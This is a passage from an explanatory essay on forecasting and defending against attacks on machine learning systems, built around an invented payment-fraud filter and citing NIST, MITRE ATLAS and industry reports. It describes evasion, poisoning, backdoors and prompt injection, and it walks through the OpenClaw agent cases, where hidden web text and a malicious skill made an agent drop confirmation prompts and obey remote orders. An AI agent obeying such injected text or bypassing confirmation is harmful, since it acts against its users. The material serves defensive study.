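# Forecasting and defending against attacks on a deployed machine learning system

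## The attacks on a learning system and the defender's cycle

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine learning system gets its rules from examples. A spam filter learns from old mail which messages to hold back, and a malware detector learns from old programs which files to quarantine. People who profit from the system's mistakes can tamper with the examples, or with the messages and files it later classifies. They also adapt when the system changes, which is the main reason the subject needs its own methods.

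Such attacks happen outside laboratories, and many are crude. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks by people who wore masks or showed deepfakes, photographs or videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. A New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud, according to federal prosecutors. When researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had doctored, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

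The defender of a deployed system has to identify who might attack it, forecast what they will do, protect the training data and the running model, and then decide when to retrain the model. Time and money are limited, so the defender also has to divide effort between these stages.

### Training, operation and the assumption that joins them

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers fit a collection of examples, each usually carrying a label with the right answer. In operation (many authors say deployment) the finished model meets new cases without labels and has to judge them. Developers predict its performance in operation from its performance on data they already hold, and the prediction rests on an assumption: the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones. If x stands for the features of a case and y for its true class, the assumption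 reads

p_training(x, y) = p_operation(x, y).

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that the standard tests depend on the assumption that new data will resemble the data already collected. Those tests repeatedly split the collected data into training and test sets, so they can only measure how well the model does on similar data.

An attacker breaks the equality on purpose. If the distribution is written as p(y)·p(x | y), the attacker can alter p(y) by changing how many malicious cases arrive, or p(x | y) by changing what a malicious case looks like. An experiment by Biggio, Fumera and Roli shows how misleading a test figure can then be. They took a system that checks identity by face and fingerprint together and chose a setting at which it wrongly accepted one impostor in 1,000. At that setting, impostors with a perfect copy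 of a client's face got through 10% of the time, and those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got through about 70% of the time. Biggio, Fumera and Roli concede that perfect copies may be too pessimistic an assumption, but the one-in-1,000 figure applied only to impostors who presented their own faces and fingerprints.

Data also change when nobody means harm. For example, people shop differently in December. An attacker's changes are different because they depend on the model. Fraudsters who discover that a huge transaction gets flagged may start sending several small ones.

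In an invented example, a payment company uses a filter to detect fraud. The filter takes the features of each payment (the amount, the hour, the recipient, the device and the account's history) and produces a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that fraud is more likely. The company lets low-scoring payments through and holds high-scoring ones. Its labels come from customers, who report payments they did not make and confirm held payments that they did make. From time to time, the company trains a new version of the filter on these reports. Fraudsters can attack this system in two ways. They can disguise a payment so that it scores low, or they can open accounts and file false reports, confirming fraudulent payments or reporting honest ones as fraud, so that the next version of the filter scores payments wrongly. The company sees the payments and reports but not what the fraudsters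 want, what they know or what their attacks cost them.

### Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection

An evasion attack changes an input to a running model so that the model misjudges it. The model itself stays as it was. The usual illustration is by now a piece of history. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a fairly simple neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, and it recognised 99% of them. They then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method, an attack from the mid-2010s, and accuracy fell to 62%. For each pixel the method works out whether a lighter or a darker shade would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

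x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the network's loss, a measure of its error on image x with true label y, and ε is the size of the shift. The attacker needs only this one calculation, with no search. After the shift, the network classified a "2" as a 7, although it still looked like a 2 to people. But the calculation requires the network's exact architecture and weights, and Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that attackers in security settings usually have them.

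The attacker in their spam example has to do much less, only adding to each spam message a single word common in honest mail. This cut a standard filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. Naveiro ran attacks of this sort against four kinds of classifier in *Adversarial ML*, a set of undated lecture slides. On clean mail a random forest was the most accurate at 94.6%, followed by logistic regression, a neural network and, last, naive Bayes at 89.1%. On attacked mail the order reversed, with naive Bayes first at 77.4% and the random forest last at 66.3%, so a developer who chose the most accurate classifier on clean mail would have ended up with the worst of the four. Naive Bayes's lead over the neural network was within the margin of error.

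A poisoning attack tampers with the data from which a model learns. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that damages the model's performance in general from targeted poisoning, which aims at a few chosen cases, and from backdoor poisoning. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into an input, which the model then misclassifies. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the model's inputs. False reports to the invented filter are poisoning, and they could serve any of these purposes. In a targeted attack, for example, a ring of accounts might vouch for every fraudulent payment to one shop and leave the filter working normally for all other payments.

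Privacy attacks extract information that the operator meant to keep private, either about the training data, such as whether it includes a particular person's record, or about the model. Attackers often use this information to prepare another attack. For example, a fraudster might send small payments, note which ones the company holds, and use what this reveals about the invented filter to evade it.

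Prompt injection came with language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, to make it do what the attacker wants. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, in the indirect form, put them in a web page, email or document that the model processes for someone else. Like evasion, prompt injection manipulates the inputs of a trained model, but it can cause an action as well as a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues list it under four goals, more than an evasion attack on a classifier could serve.

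### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

Threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who attacks and how, needs to be sorted into categories. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field's first decade, uses the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and most later authors use similar categories.

An attacker who violates integrity gets particular malicious cases past the system while it goes on working normally for everyone else. An attacker who violates availability makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for example by causing so many false alarms that the operator switches it off. An attacker who violates privacy steals information, as already described. Attacks also range from targeted to indiscriminate, but the meaning of "targeted" varies. Biggio and Roli use it for an attack on particular cases, users or services. Rios Insua and colleagues use it for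 an attack on a small number of defenders, perhaps only one. Other authors use it for an attack that forces a specific wrong answer.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white box, where the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, to black box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray box covers everything in between. A gray-box attacker commonly collects similar data, trains a surrogate model, develops an attack against the surrogate and tries it on the real target, where it often succeeds. Biggio and Roli also call the black-box case "zero knowledge", but they add that the attacker always knows something. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program won't fool a detector that analyzes programs as they run, so the attacker must at least know whether the detector works that way.

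Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and note that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Rios Insua and colleagues think gray-box attacks are the most common in security and white-box attacks are very rare, except perhaps from insiders. A gray-box attack seems more likely against the invented filter. Its fraudsters know that amounts and timing matter, and each query uses up a payment and possibly an account, so 1,000 queries is a lot. A white-box test is still worth running because it measures the worst case.

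An attacker's capability is what they can access or change. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker may control the training data, the inputs in operation, the model's parameters or the source code, or may have only query access. Some attackers can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Rios Insua and colleagues also include attackers who change the situation around the data, such as a spammer who sends more spam. Every capability has limits. For example, altered malware must still run, and a disguised payment must still deliver the money.

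Biggio and Roli put the headings together in an optimisation problem. Let Φ be the set of changes the attacker is able to make, θ what the attacker knows, and A(a, θ) how well a change a serves the attacker's goal. The attack to expect is then

a* = arg max A(a, θ), over all a in Φ.

The table below arranges the attacks on the invented filter by goal and by what the fraudsters touch.

| What the attacker touches | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
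|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in operation | Evasion: a disguised payment scores low | Inputs that use up computing time and delay honest payments | Test payments that show how the filter scores |
| Training data | Poisoning: false confirmations teach the filter to pass one kind of fraud | Poisoning: false reports teach the filter to hold honest payments | Poisoning that makes a later model leak data (so far a concern for generative models) |

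Biggio and Roli left two of these six cells empty in 2017, those for availability attacks through inputs and privacy attacks through training data. By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues had entries for both. A defender who uses such a table as a checklist should therefore treat an empty cell as an attack that nobody has published yet.

### The current vocabulary and its extension to agents

NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December 2026, so the wording may still change. The draft keeps the hierarchy of learning methods, stages of attack, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, but replaces the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, in which a language model can act through tools such as a web browser, and indexes these attacks separately. The March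 2025 edition had one index for predictive systems and another for generative ones, and covered the security of agents in less than a page. In January 2026, a NIST notice on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) cited research by agency staff on agent hijacking and listed the 2025 taxonomy among the agency's resources on agent security.

The older vocabulary is enough for a system that only scores payments. The new index would become useful if the invented company let an agent read customers' disputes and issue refunds, because a fraudster could then write instructions to the agent in a dispute.

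### Waiting for attacks or simulating them

Defenders have traditionally responded to attacks only after they happen. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the resulting cycle, called the reactive arms race, with a spam filter. A spammer finds that the word "cheap" gets mail blocked and writes "che4p" instead. The designer collects the new spam and retrains the filter to recognise "che4p", and the spammer thinks of another spelling.

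The cycle of attack and defense can go on for years and through several technologies. Around 2005, spammers began to put their text into images, where word filters could not find it. Designers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to their images, much like the distorted lettering that websites use to keep out spammers' programs, and designers turned to classifiers trained on visual features. Image spam later declined, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues note that it is debatable whether the classifiers were the cause, because images also took longer to produce and more bandwidth to send. Spammers may have stopped using images for those reasons.

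In the proactive arms race, the designer models the attacker, simulates the attack, fixes the weaknesses it exposes, and repeats the cycle, all before deployment. This can change design decisions that look settled. When Biggio, Fumera and Roli designed a network intrusion detector, they compared two settings, one of which fitted the training examples more tightly and did slightly better on clean data. They then simulated an attacker who slips malicious traffic into the training set. With only about 1% of such traffic, the tighter-fitting version already did worse than the other, which barely changed until the share passed 30%. Accepting slightly lower accuracy on clean data therefore made the detector much more secure against this attack.

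A simulation can make a system look more secure than it is if the simulated attacker is too weak. Biggio and Roli describe a case from 2013 in which two researchers tested a detector of malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion worked on 0.025% of malicious files. The researchers concluded that the detector's nonlinear form made it robust, but they had used an attack suited to linear models. Once others followed the gradient of the nonlinear model itself, that kind of detector was evaded too. Even a good simulation leaves out attacks the designer fails to imagine. Biggio, Corona and colleagues expect it to delay attackers by making them spend more time, skill and money to find the next weakness.

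### From a game to a workflow

The proactive approach began in spam filtering. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary. They complain that newer papers start the field's history in 2014, with neural networks. Solving the game fully would mean finding an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but computing one quickly becomes intractable. According to Rios Insua and colleagues, Dalvi's group instead computed one move at a time. The defender computes the best classifier for clean data, the attacker computes the best attack on that classifier, the defender computes the best reply to that attack, and so on.

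Each player must know the other's costs and gains to compute the other's best move. Game theorists call this assumption common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, and knows that this is known. Fraudsters hide this information, and even Dalvi's group had reservations about assuming perfect knowledge. Biggio and Roli turned the scheme into looser, practical advice, with three "golden rules" for the designer: know the adversary, be proactive and protect the system. Rios Insua and colleagues turned the rules into a pipeline of modelling threats, simulating attacks and protecting the algorithm. Naveiro's slides list the steps as gathering intelligence, forecasting likely attacks and protecting.

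Biggio, Fumera and Roli recommend what-if simulation rather than forecasting attacks, because they think nobody can predict which attacks a classifier will meet. Rios Insua and Naveiro accept the uncertainty but want to include it in the calculation, as probabilities over what the attacker wants and believes. Their approach is called adversarial risk analysis. The choice matters when a defender cannot guard against everything. A simulation can show that false reports would ruin the invented filter, but the company also has to know whether fraudsters are likely to send them.

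The defender's work continues after protections are in place. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its taxonomy, that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns prompts, not payments, and it does not show attackers how to find the prompts that work. Vassilev still concludes from it that defenders should keep searching for new attacks, update their defences, and prepare to limit the damage and recover, until an attack takes more resources than attackers have.

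Updating the hypothetical filter means retraining it, which has drawbacks and restarts the cycle for the company. The new version scores payments differently, so the fraudsters start probing again, and what the company had learned about their habits begins to go out of date. The new version has also been trained on every report filed since the previous version, including the false ones.

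## Gathering intelligence about attackers

The payment company in the invented example has to work out who its attackers are from the payments and reports it sees. It aims to profile each likely attacker, recording what the attacker wants, what they can see, change and spend, and how the company knows. The headings in NIST's draft taxonomy cover most of this, but spending deserves its own heading because criminals rarely attempt an attack that costs more than it earns.

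### Building a profile

The company starts with its own system. The filter protects customers' money, the company's money (since it refunds victims) and the smooth processing of honest payments. Attackers can reach it through payments and customers' reports. They might also break into the computers it runs on, and some employees can change the score above which it holds a payment.

The company then asks who gains from each kind of error. Thieves gain when a fraudulent payment passes, and an extortionist might gain if the filter held thousands of legitimate ones. Asking only who would want to attack the model would miss people who affect the filter without meaning to. For example, a customer who buys a phone, keeps it and reports the payment as fraud just wants a refund, but the report adds an ordinary purchase labeled as fraud to the training data for the next version of the filter.

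The company writes down what each potential attacker can see, change and spend. A thief with a stolen login, for example, can choose the amount of a payment but cannot rewrite three years of account history. Spending includes money, time, stolen logins and the accounts that attackers lose when the company closes them.

Every entry then lists its evidence and a confidence level. In the invented profile below, "high" means that the company has seen what the entry describes in several separate cases, or that it follows from how the system works. "Medium" means one well-documented case or several indirect signs. "Low" means a guess, a comparison with other companies or a single outside source. All the figures are invented and cover one year.

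| Attacker | Entry | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account thieves | Want to move money out before the owner notices | 60 thefts that customers reported | High |
| | Can see whether the company holds a payment, but not its score | Small test payments came before 40 of the 60 thefts | Medium |
| | Can change the amount, hour and recipient | Payment records of the same thefts | High |
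| | Can make a payment seem to come from the owner's device | Two thefts with a familiar device, cause unknown | Low |
| | Pay about $15 for a stolen login | One security firm's report on criminal markets | Low |
| Ring with its own accounts | Wants the filter to pass payments to shops it controls | One ring of 30 accounts, now closed | Medium |
| | Can confirm its own held payments as honest | Every account can do this; the ring did it 12 times | High |
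| | Can spend months making accounts look ordinary | Age of the 30 accounts at their first false report | Medium |
| Refund cheats | Want their money back for goods they keep | Disputes that shops disproved with delivery records | High |
| | Know nothing about the filter | No evidence either way | Low |
| Intruder | Could copy the filter or change its settings | None at this company; intrusions elsewhere | Low |

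Each entry needs its own rating because the company can know exactly how thieves choose amounts and have almost no idea what they pay for logins. A low rating means the company is guessing about that entry, not that an attack is unlikely or harmless. The company will need a wide range for that entry when it converts the profile into probabilities.

### The company's own records and shared incidents

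The company's logs and closed fraud cases are its best source of intelligence, because they concern this filter and these attackers. Analysts can use the logs to link payments made from one device, find test payments made before a theft, and check whether thieves changed their habits after the last version of the filter went live. Case files can also include how the thieves got the logins, which analysts couldn't learn from the payment data.

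These records are least reliable for poisoning attacks. The owner usually complains when thieves empty an account, but when a fraud ring confirms its own fraudulent payment, the log contains a held payment that the customer confirmed, just as it would for an honest payment.

A little arithmetic shows how far this can distort the picture. If n cases come to light and the company notices a fraction d of all cases, the true number is

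N = n / d.

Suppose customers of the invented company report 90% of thefts, so the 60 known thefts imply a total of about 67. Investigators may have caught anywhere from 5% to 50% of false confirmations, so the 12 known ones imply a total between 24 and 240. Theft is five times as common as false confirmation in the raw counts, but false confirmation could actually be more common.

The company can narrow this range by checking cases that nobody complained about. Suppose it received 10,000 confirmations in the year, and investigators closely examine 500 chosen at random. If they find five false ones, and can recognise a false one when they look, the best estimate for the year is 100, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 230. The company still wouldn't know whether theft or false confirmation is more common, but it would know that it had missed most of the false confirmations.

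Other companies' incidents can fill some of the gaps, if those companies will talk about them. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and the fear of showing other criminals what works. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, tries to overcome this reluctance by collecting reports in protected or anonymous form. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a system for capturing AI incidents that it set up with 15 partners, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Competing banks also gave MITRE fraud data for a shared framework, and MITRE attributes their trust partly to its lack of commercial interests.

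### MITRE ATLAS and its grades of evidence

ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström, Lambert and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Microsoft researchers, had already called for a similar catalogue. The researchers had interviewed 28 organisations, only five of which had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

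A tactic in ATLAS is the attacker's purpose at one step of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, the tactic "AI Attack Staging" is preparing an attack on a particular model, and one technique for it is "Create Proxy AI Model", which means training a surrogate. A case study follows a single attack or demonstration through its steps and names the technique used at each. One case study, cited in a MITRE (2023) fact sheet, covers an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused more than $77 million in losses. ATLAS also lists mitigations, which are measures against particular techniques. The invented ring's false confirmations would come under "Poison Training Data", and a thief's disguised payments under "Evade AI Model".

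The catalogue is growing fast. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By late May 2026, MITRE's (2026) published data file had 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, cites MITRE's site for totals of 170 techniques (probably including sub-techniques), 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Much of this growth comes from MITRE and its partners extending the catalogue to AI agents, so it is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

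Since September 2025, MITRE has also given every technique a maturity grade based on the evidence for its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is "demonstrated" if it has worked on a realistic AI system in a demonstration or a red team exercise, where people attack a system with its owner's permission. It is "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The grades help a defender prioritize attacks that have already happened over those that exist only in papers. But a defender shouldn't copy them straight into the confidence column of a profile, because one incident anywhere is enough for "realized", while a technique that thieves use every week could stay at "feasible" if nobody has written it up.

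Case studies need the same caution. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined whether supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, had been carried out maliciously against an unwilling organisation. Often they had not. In some cases academics had attacked a real product without malice, and in others the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. MITRE states that ATLAS draws on realistic demonstrations as well as observed attacks, but EC-Council describes all 57 case studies as "real-world", so a reader could easily take them all for crimes.

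Criminals attacking a payment company have to get the money out as well as fool the model. MITRE published a separate catalogue for this in April 2026, the Fight Fraud Framework or F3. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that it takes five tactics from ATT&CK and adds two that ATT&CK lacks. "Positioning" is what fraudsters do after they get in to prepare the fraud, and "monetization" is how they convert what they took into usable funds. In a hypothetical theft, the thief might replace the phone number on a stolen account so that the owner gets no alert, then pay an accomplice's shop. Replacing the number is positioning, and it gives the company a chance to notice the thief before any payment reaches the filter.

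*MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes a technique only if the institution can see its effects during the incident. That makes sense for a tool meant to help banks detect fraud, but it excludes any false confirmation that nobody caught. In a foreword, Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that fraudsters work together to probe defences and can turn an isolated problem into a large attack within hours. If so, a profile that the company revises once a year will be out of date for much of the year.

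### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE tried a quicker way of turning incidents into intelligence. It examined four cases involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and connected accounts without continuous supervision. The cases were dated between 25 January and 3 February, and MITRE (2026) published its findings on 9 February.

In the first case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords and keys for connected services from the agent's configuration file, and could take full control of the agent's container, the isolated environment it ran in, by giving the agent instructions in its chat window. In the second, researchers ran a demonstration in which they hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that OpenClaw users download from a shared registry.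 They exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the third, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's machine. In the fourth, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, wrote a web page with hidden text that imitated the agent's internal control markers. The agent ran a tool without asking the user, and the tool planted instructions in the agent's future prompts, which let an attacker keep sending it orders from a remote server.

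MITRE's analysts matched the steps of each case to ATLAS techniques and combined the sequences into one graph. The main recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these chokepoints on which adversaries rely. A defender who cannot fix every weakness can concentrate on the steps that several attacks share. MITRE also identified seven new techniques and listed mitigations for most of what it found, but it listed the mitigations for changing the agent's configuration, one of the recurring techniques, as "Still Under Investigation".

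The method is useful, but "likeliest" in Sundar's title is an overstatement. All four cases were researchers' discoveries or demonstrations, so the graph records what researchers chose to try in about ten days. Criminals may prefer a more mundane attack, such as only collecting passwords from the exposed control panels. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, but the maturity grade doesn't measure how often anyone uses a technique.

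A shared step is also not necessarily one that attackers need. Suppose that the invented company draws three of its frauds in the same way:

- stolen login → test payment → several small payments → transfer to an outside bank
- stolen login → new phone number → one large payment → transfer to an outside bank
- new accounts → false confirmations → payments to a complicit shop → transfer to an outside bank

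All three frauds involved a bank transfer, and two involved a stolen login. Delaying first transfers to unfamiliar banks would therefore have slowed all three. Before calling the transfer a chokepoint, the company has to find out whether the criminals could have bought gift cards instead. The graph doesn't show this, because it contains only the routes criminals have already taken.

MITRE has since made quick investigations part of its routine. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the results of Secure AI, the project in which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its member companies extend ATLAS. The project helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, presumably the OpenClaw one, as a model for investigating major AI incidents as they happen. It also added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and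 more than 20 case studies, and let users filter the catalogue by maturity. MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month. Cunningham and Dotter also describe work on threat emulation, in which defenders replay known attacks on their own systems. This work begins with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI

A security firm's report on "AI threats" may be about people who attack AI systems or people who use AI to attack something else. Many reports are mainly about the second group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026), for example, covers the misuse of Gemini and other AI tools. For the invented company, such a report is evidence about what attackers can do and how much it costs them, but only occasionally about how they would fool a fraud filter.

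The most detailed figures come from a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what the users did to ATT&CK techniques. Of these users, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection in some way. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network they had broken into.

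Some of the banned users got help with automated account management and with evading canvas fingerprinting, a method by which websites recognise a device from the way its browser draws an image. The invented filter uses the device as one of its features, and the ring's main expense is running many accounts that look ordinary. The device feature and the expense of running accounts may therefore be weaker defences than the company's past cases suggest. The profile's entry on faking a device should stay at low confidence because nothing in Anthropic's data concerns this company, but investigators now have a good reason to look into it.

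Anthropic sees only the attackers it catches among its own users, and Guru and colleagues studied only the accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. The share of users they scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not predictions of whether an attack will succeed, so the 56% is not a forecast.

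*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, describes prompt logs that attackers left on their own machines while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs cover several companies' models, and some record behaviour that no single AI company would see. For instance, one attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored version, which did what the attacker asked. In the first company's records, that attacker would appear to have stopped. The logs are also biased, since they come from attackers careless enough to leave them where Talos could find them.

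Talos and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters, but they measured different things. Biasini, at Talos, judged the quality of what attackers had built. He found that their existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI, and that novices ended up with limited tools they could hardly improve. Guru and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a risk score that combines the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They found that technical sophistication had only a weak correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score. Talos's finding is more useful for the profile because it suggests that AI will bring the company more clumsy thieves as well as some more capable ones, so the company should not assume that every thief with an AI assistant now works like an expert.

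Microsoft's report *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes familiar kinds of attack on exposed AI installations, including attacks through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to various language models. The intruders stole credentials, secured lasting access and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. They didn't need to deceive a model to get the computing power for mining. A similar intruder at the invented company might still come across the filter and sell a copy. Thieves who had been watching which payments the company holds could buy that copy and would then have white-box knowledge of the filter. The intruder therefore stays in the profile, although there is no local evidence of one.

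MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques among the October 2026 additions to ATT&CK. In June, Guru and colleagues had complained that every action they observed fitted an existing category, but that no category covered the use of an agent to connect many steps without human help, which was what made the worst attackers dangerous. One espionage group received the maximum risk score with 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. The number of techniques recorded for an attacker is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the attacker is.

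The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests in them. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and AI developers want to show that they catch abuse. These interests affect which cases they investigate and publicise, though they don't make the evidence false, and outsiders can rarely check the underlying data. Independent confirmation is limited. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which criminals used AI, lists 289 cases up to 17 November 2026, of which only 57 had two or more independent publishers. It grades 146 cases as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected, but a "confirmed" case may rest on a statement by the AI company alone. Its count rose from 80 cases in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but its compilers warn that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up.

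### Research assumptions and practitioners' experience

Academic papers are the richest source of possible attacks, but they often overestimate what attackers can do. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks with practitioners' accounts of how they use AI. Papers on poisoning and backdoors assumed that attackers could alter unrealistically large shares of the training data, and papers on black-box evasion assumed that attackers could make unrealistic numbers of queries. Most papers also studied a model on its own, although companies usually build models into larger systems. Other checks in the system may stop an attack that fools the model, but the rest of the system also gives attackers more places to start.

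From its random check of confirmations, the invented company estimated its own rate of poisoning: about 1% of confirmations were false, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. It can therefore put a published attack that requires poisoning a fifth of the training data near the bottom of its list. It can't dismiss poisoning altogether, because a poisoned share of about 1% was enough to harm one of the intrusion detectors that Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested.

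Practitioners' reports suggest that attacks on models do happen but are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) drew on interviews with 15 practitioners, mostly at European start-ups, and found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used an anonymous questionnaire, which can reveal incidents that companies never made public. Respondents reported some cases of evasion and poisoning, but fewer than of conventional attacks. A security analyst in the 2020 Microsoft interviews named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". These studies are small and several years old, and organisations that do not look for poisoning will report none even if it has occurred.

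Surveys about which attacks people fear are easier to find than surveys of incidents. In the summer of 2026, the consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports that half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among the five threats they felt least prepared for. More than half of the leaders PwC asked about AI-enabled attacks included data poisoning in their top five. Poisoning was also the most common fear in the 2020 interviews, where 10 organisations chose it as the attack that would hurt them most and two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used for evasion. These similar answers, six years apart, are evidence of what executives fear, so the invented company should not raise its estimate of poisoning because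 of them.

The studies of practice also predate cheap AI agents. In 2023, when researchers judged that black-box attacks needed too many queries, a fraudster sending 1,000 test payments had to open and manage the accounts largely by hand or with custom scripts. Anthropic's cases of automated account management suggest that this work is getting cheaper. The company can check whether its own attackers have noticed this by tracking the number of test payments before each theft from month to month.

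## Calculating which attacks are likely

The company now has a profile of its attackers, with wide ranges for many of the details. It then has to work out which attack they will choose. Game theorists would look for the attacker's best reply to each possible defence. Adversarial risk analysis repeats this calculation for thousands of imaginary attackers with different aims and beliefs, and turns the results into a probability for each attack.

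### The attacker's best reply

Consider an example with invented figures, in which a successful fraud is worth 1 unit to a fraudster. Disguising payments (evasion) costs the fraudster 0.2 units, and filing false reports (poisoning) costs 0.5 because it uses up accounts that took months to prepare. The company can afford only one new measure. A closer check of devices would cut the chance that evasion succeeds from 60% to 30%, while a review of confirmations would cut the chance for poisoning from 80% to 40%. The fraudster's expected gain from an attack is its chance of success minus its cost, and not attacking gains nothing. The table shows this gain next to the company's average loss in thousands of dollars.

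| Company's choice | Fraudster evades | Fraudster poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Device check | Company loses 6, fraudster gains 0.1 | Company loses 30, fraudster gains 0.3 |
| Review of confirmations | Company loses 12, fraudster gains 0.4 | Company loses 15, fraudster loses 0.1 |

If fraudsters can see which measure the company has chosen, they will answer the device check with poisoning and the review with evasion. The company would lose 30 in the first case and 12 in the second, so it should choose the review. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one side moves, and the other sees the move and replies. Write ψ_D(d, a) and ψ_A(d, a) for the expected utility of the defender and the attacker when defence d meets attack a. Utility is a number for how much somebody values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The solution is

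a*(d) = arg max ψ_A(d, a), over all attacks a,

d* = arg max ψ_D(d, a*(d)), over all defences d,

where "arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. Rios Insua and colleagues match this game to white-box attacks. The nested optimisation is hard. When Brückner and Scheffer applied the game to predictive models in 2011, they had to restrict themselves to simple classes of model.

If neither side can see the other's choice, the reasoning runs in a circle. Fraudsters would answer the device check with poisoning, the company would answer poisoning with the review, fraudsters would answer the review with evasion, and the company would answer evasion with the device check. The only equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in game theorists' terms) requires both to choose at random. The company uses the device check with the probability q that makes both attacks equally profitable:

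0.1q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), so q = 5/7.

The fraudster evades with the probability r that makes both measures equally costly to the company:

6r + 30(1 − r) = 12r + 15(1 − r), so r = 5/7.

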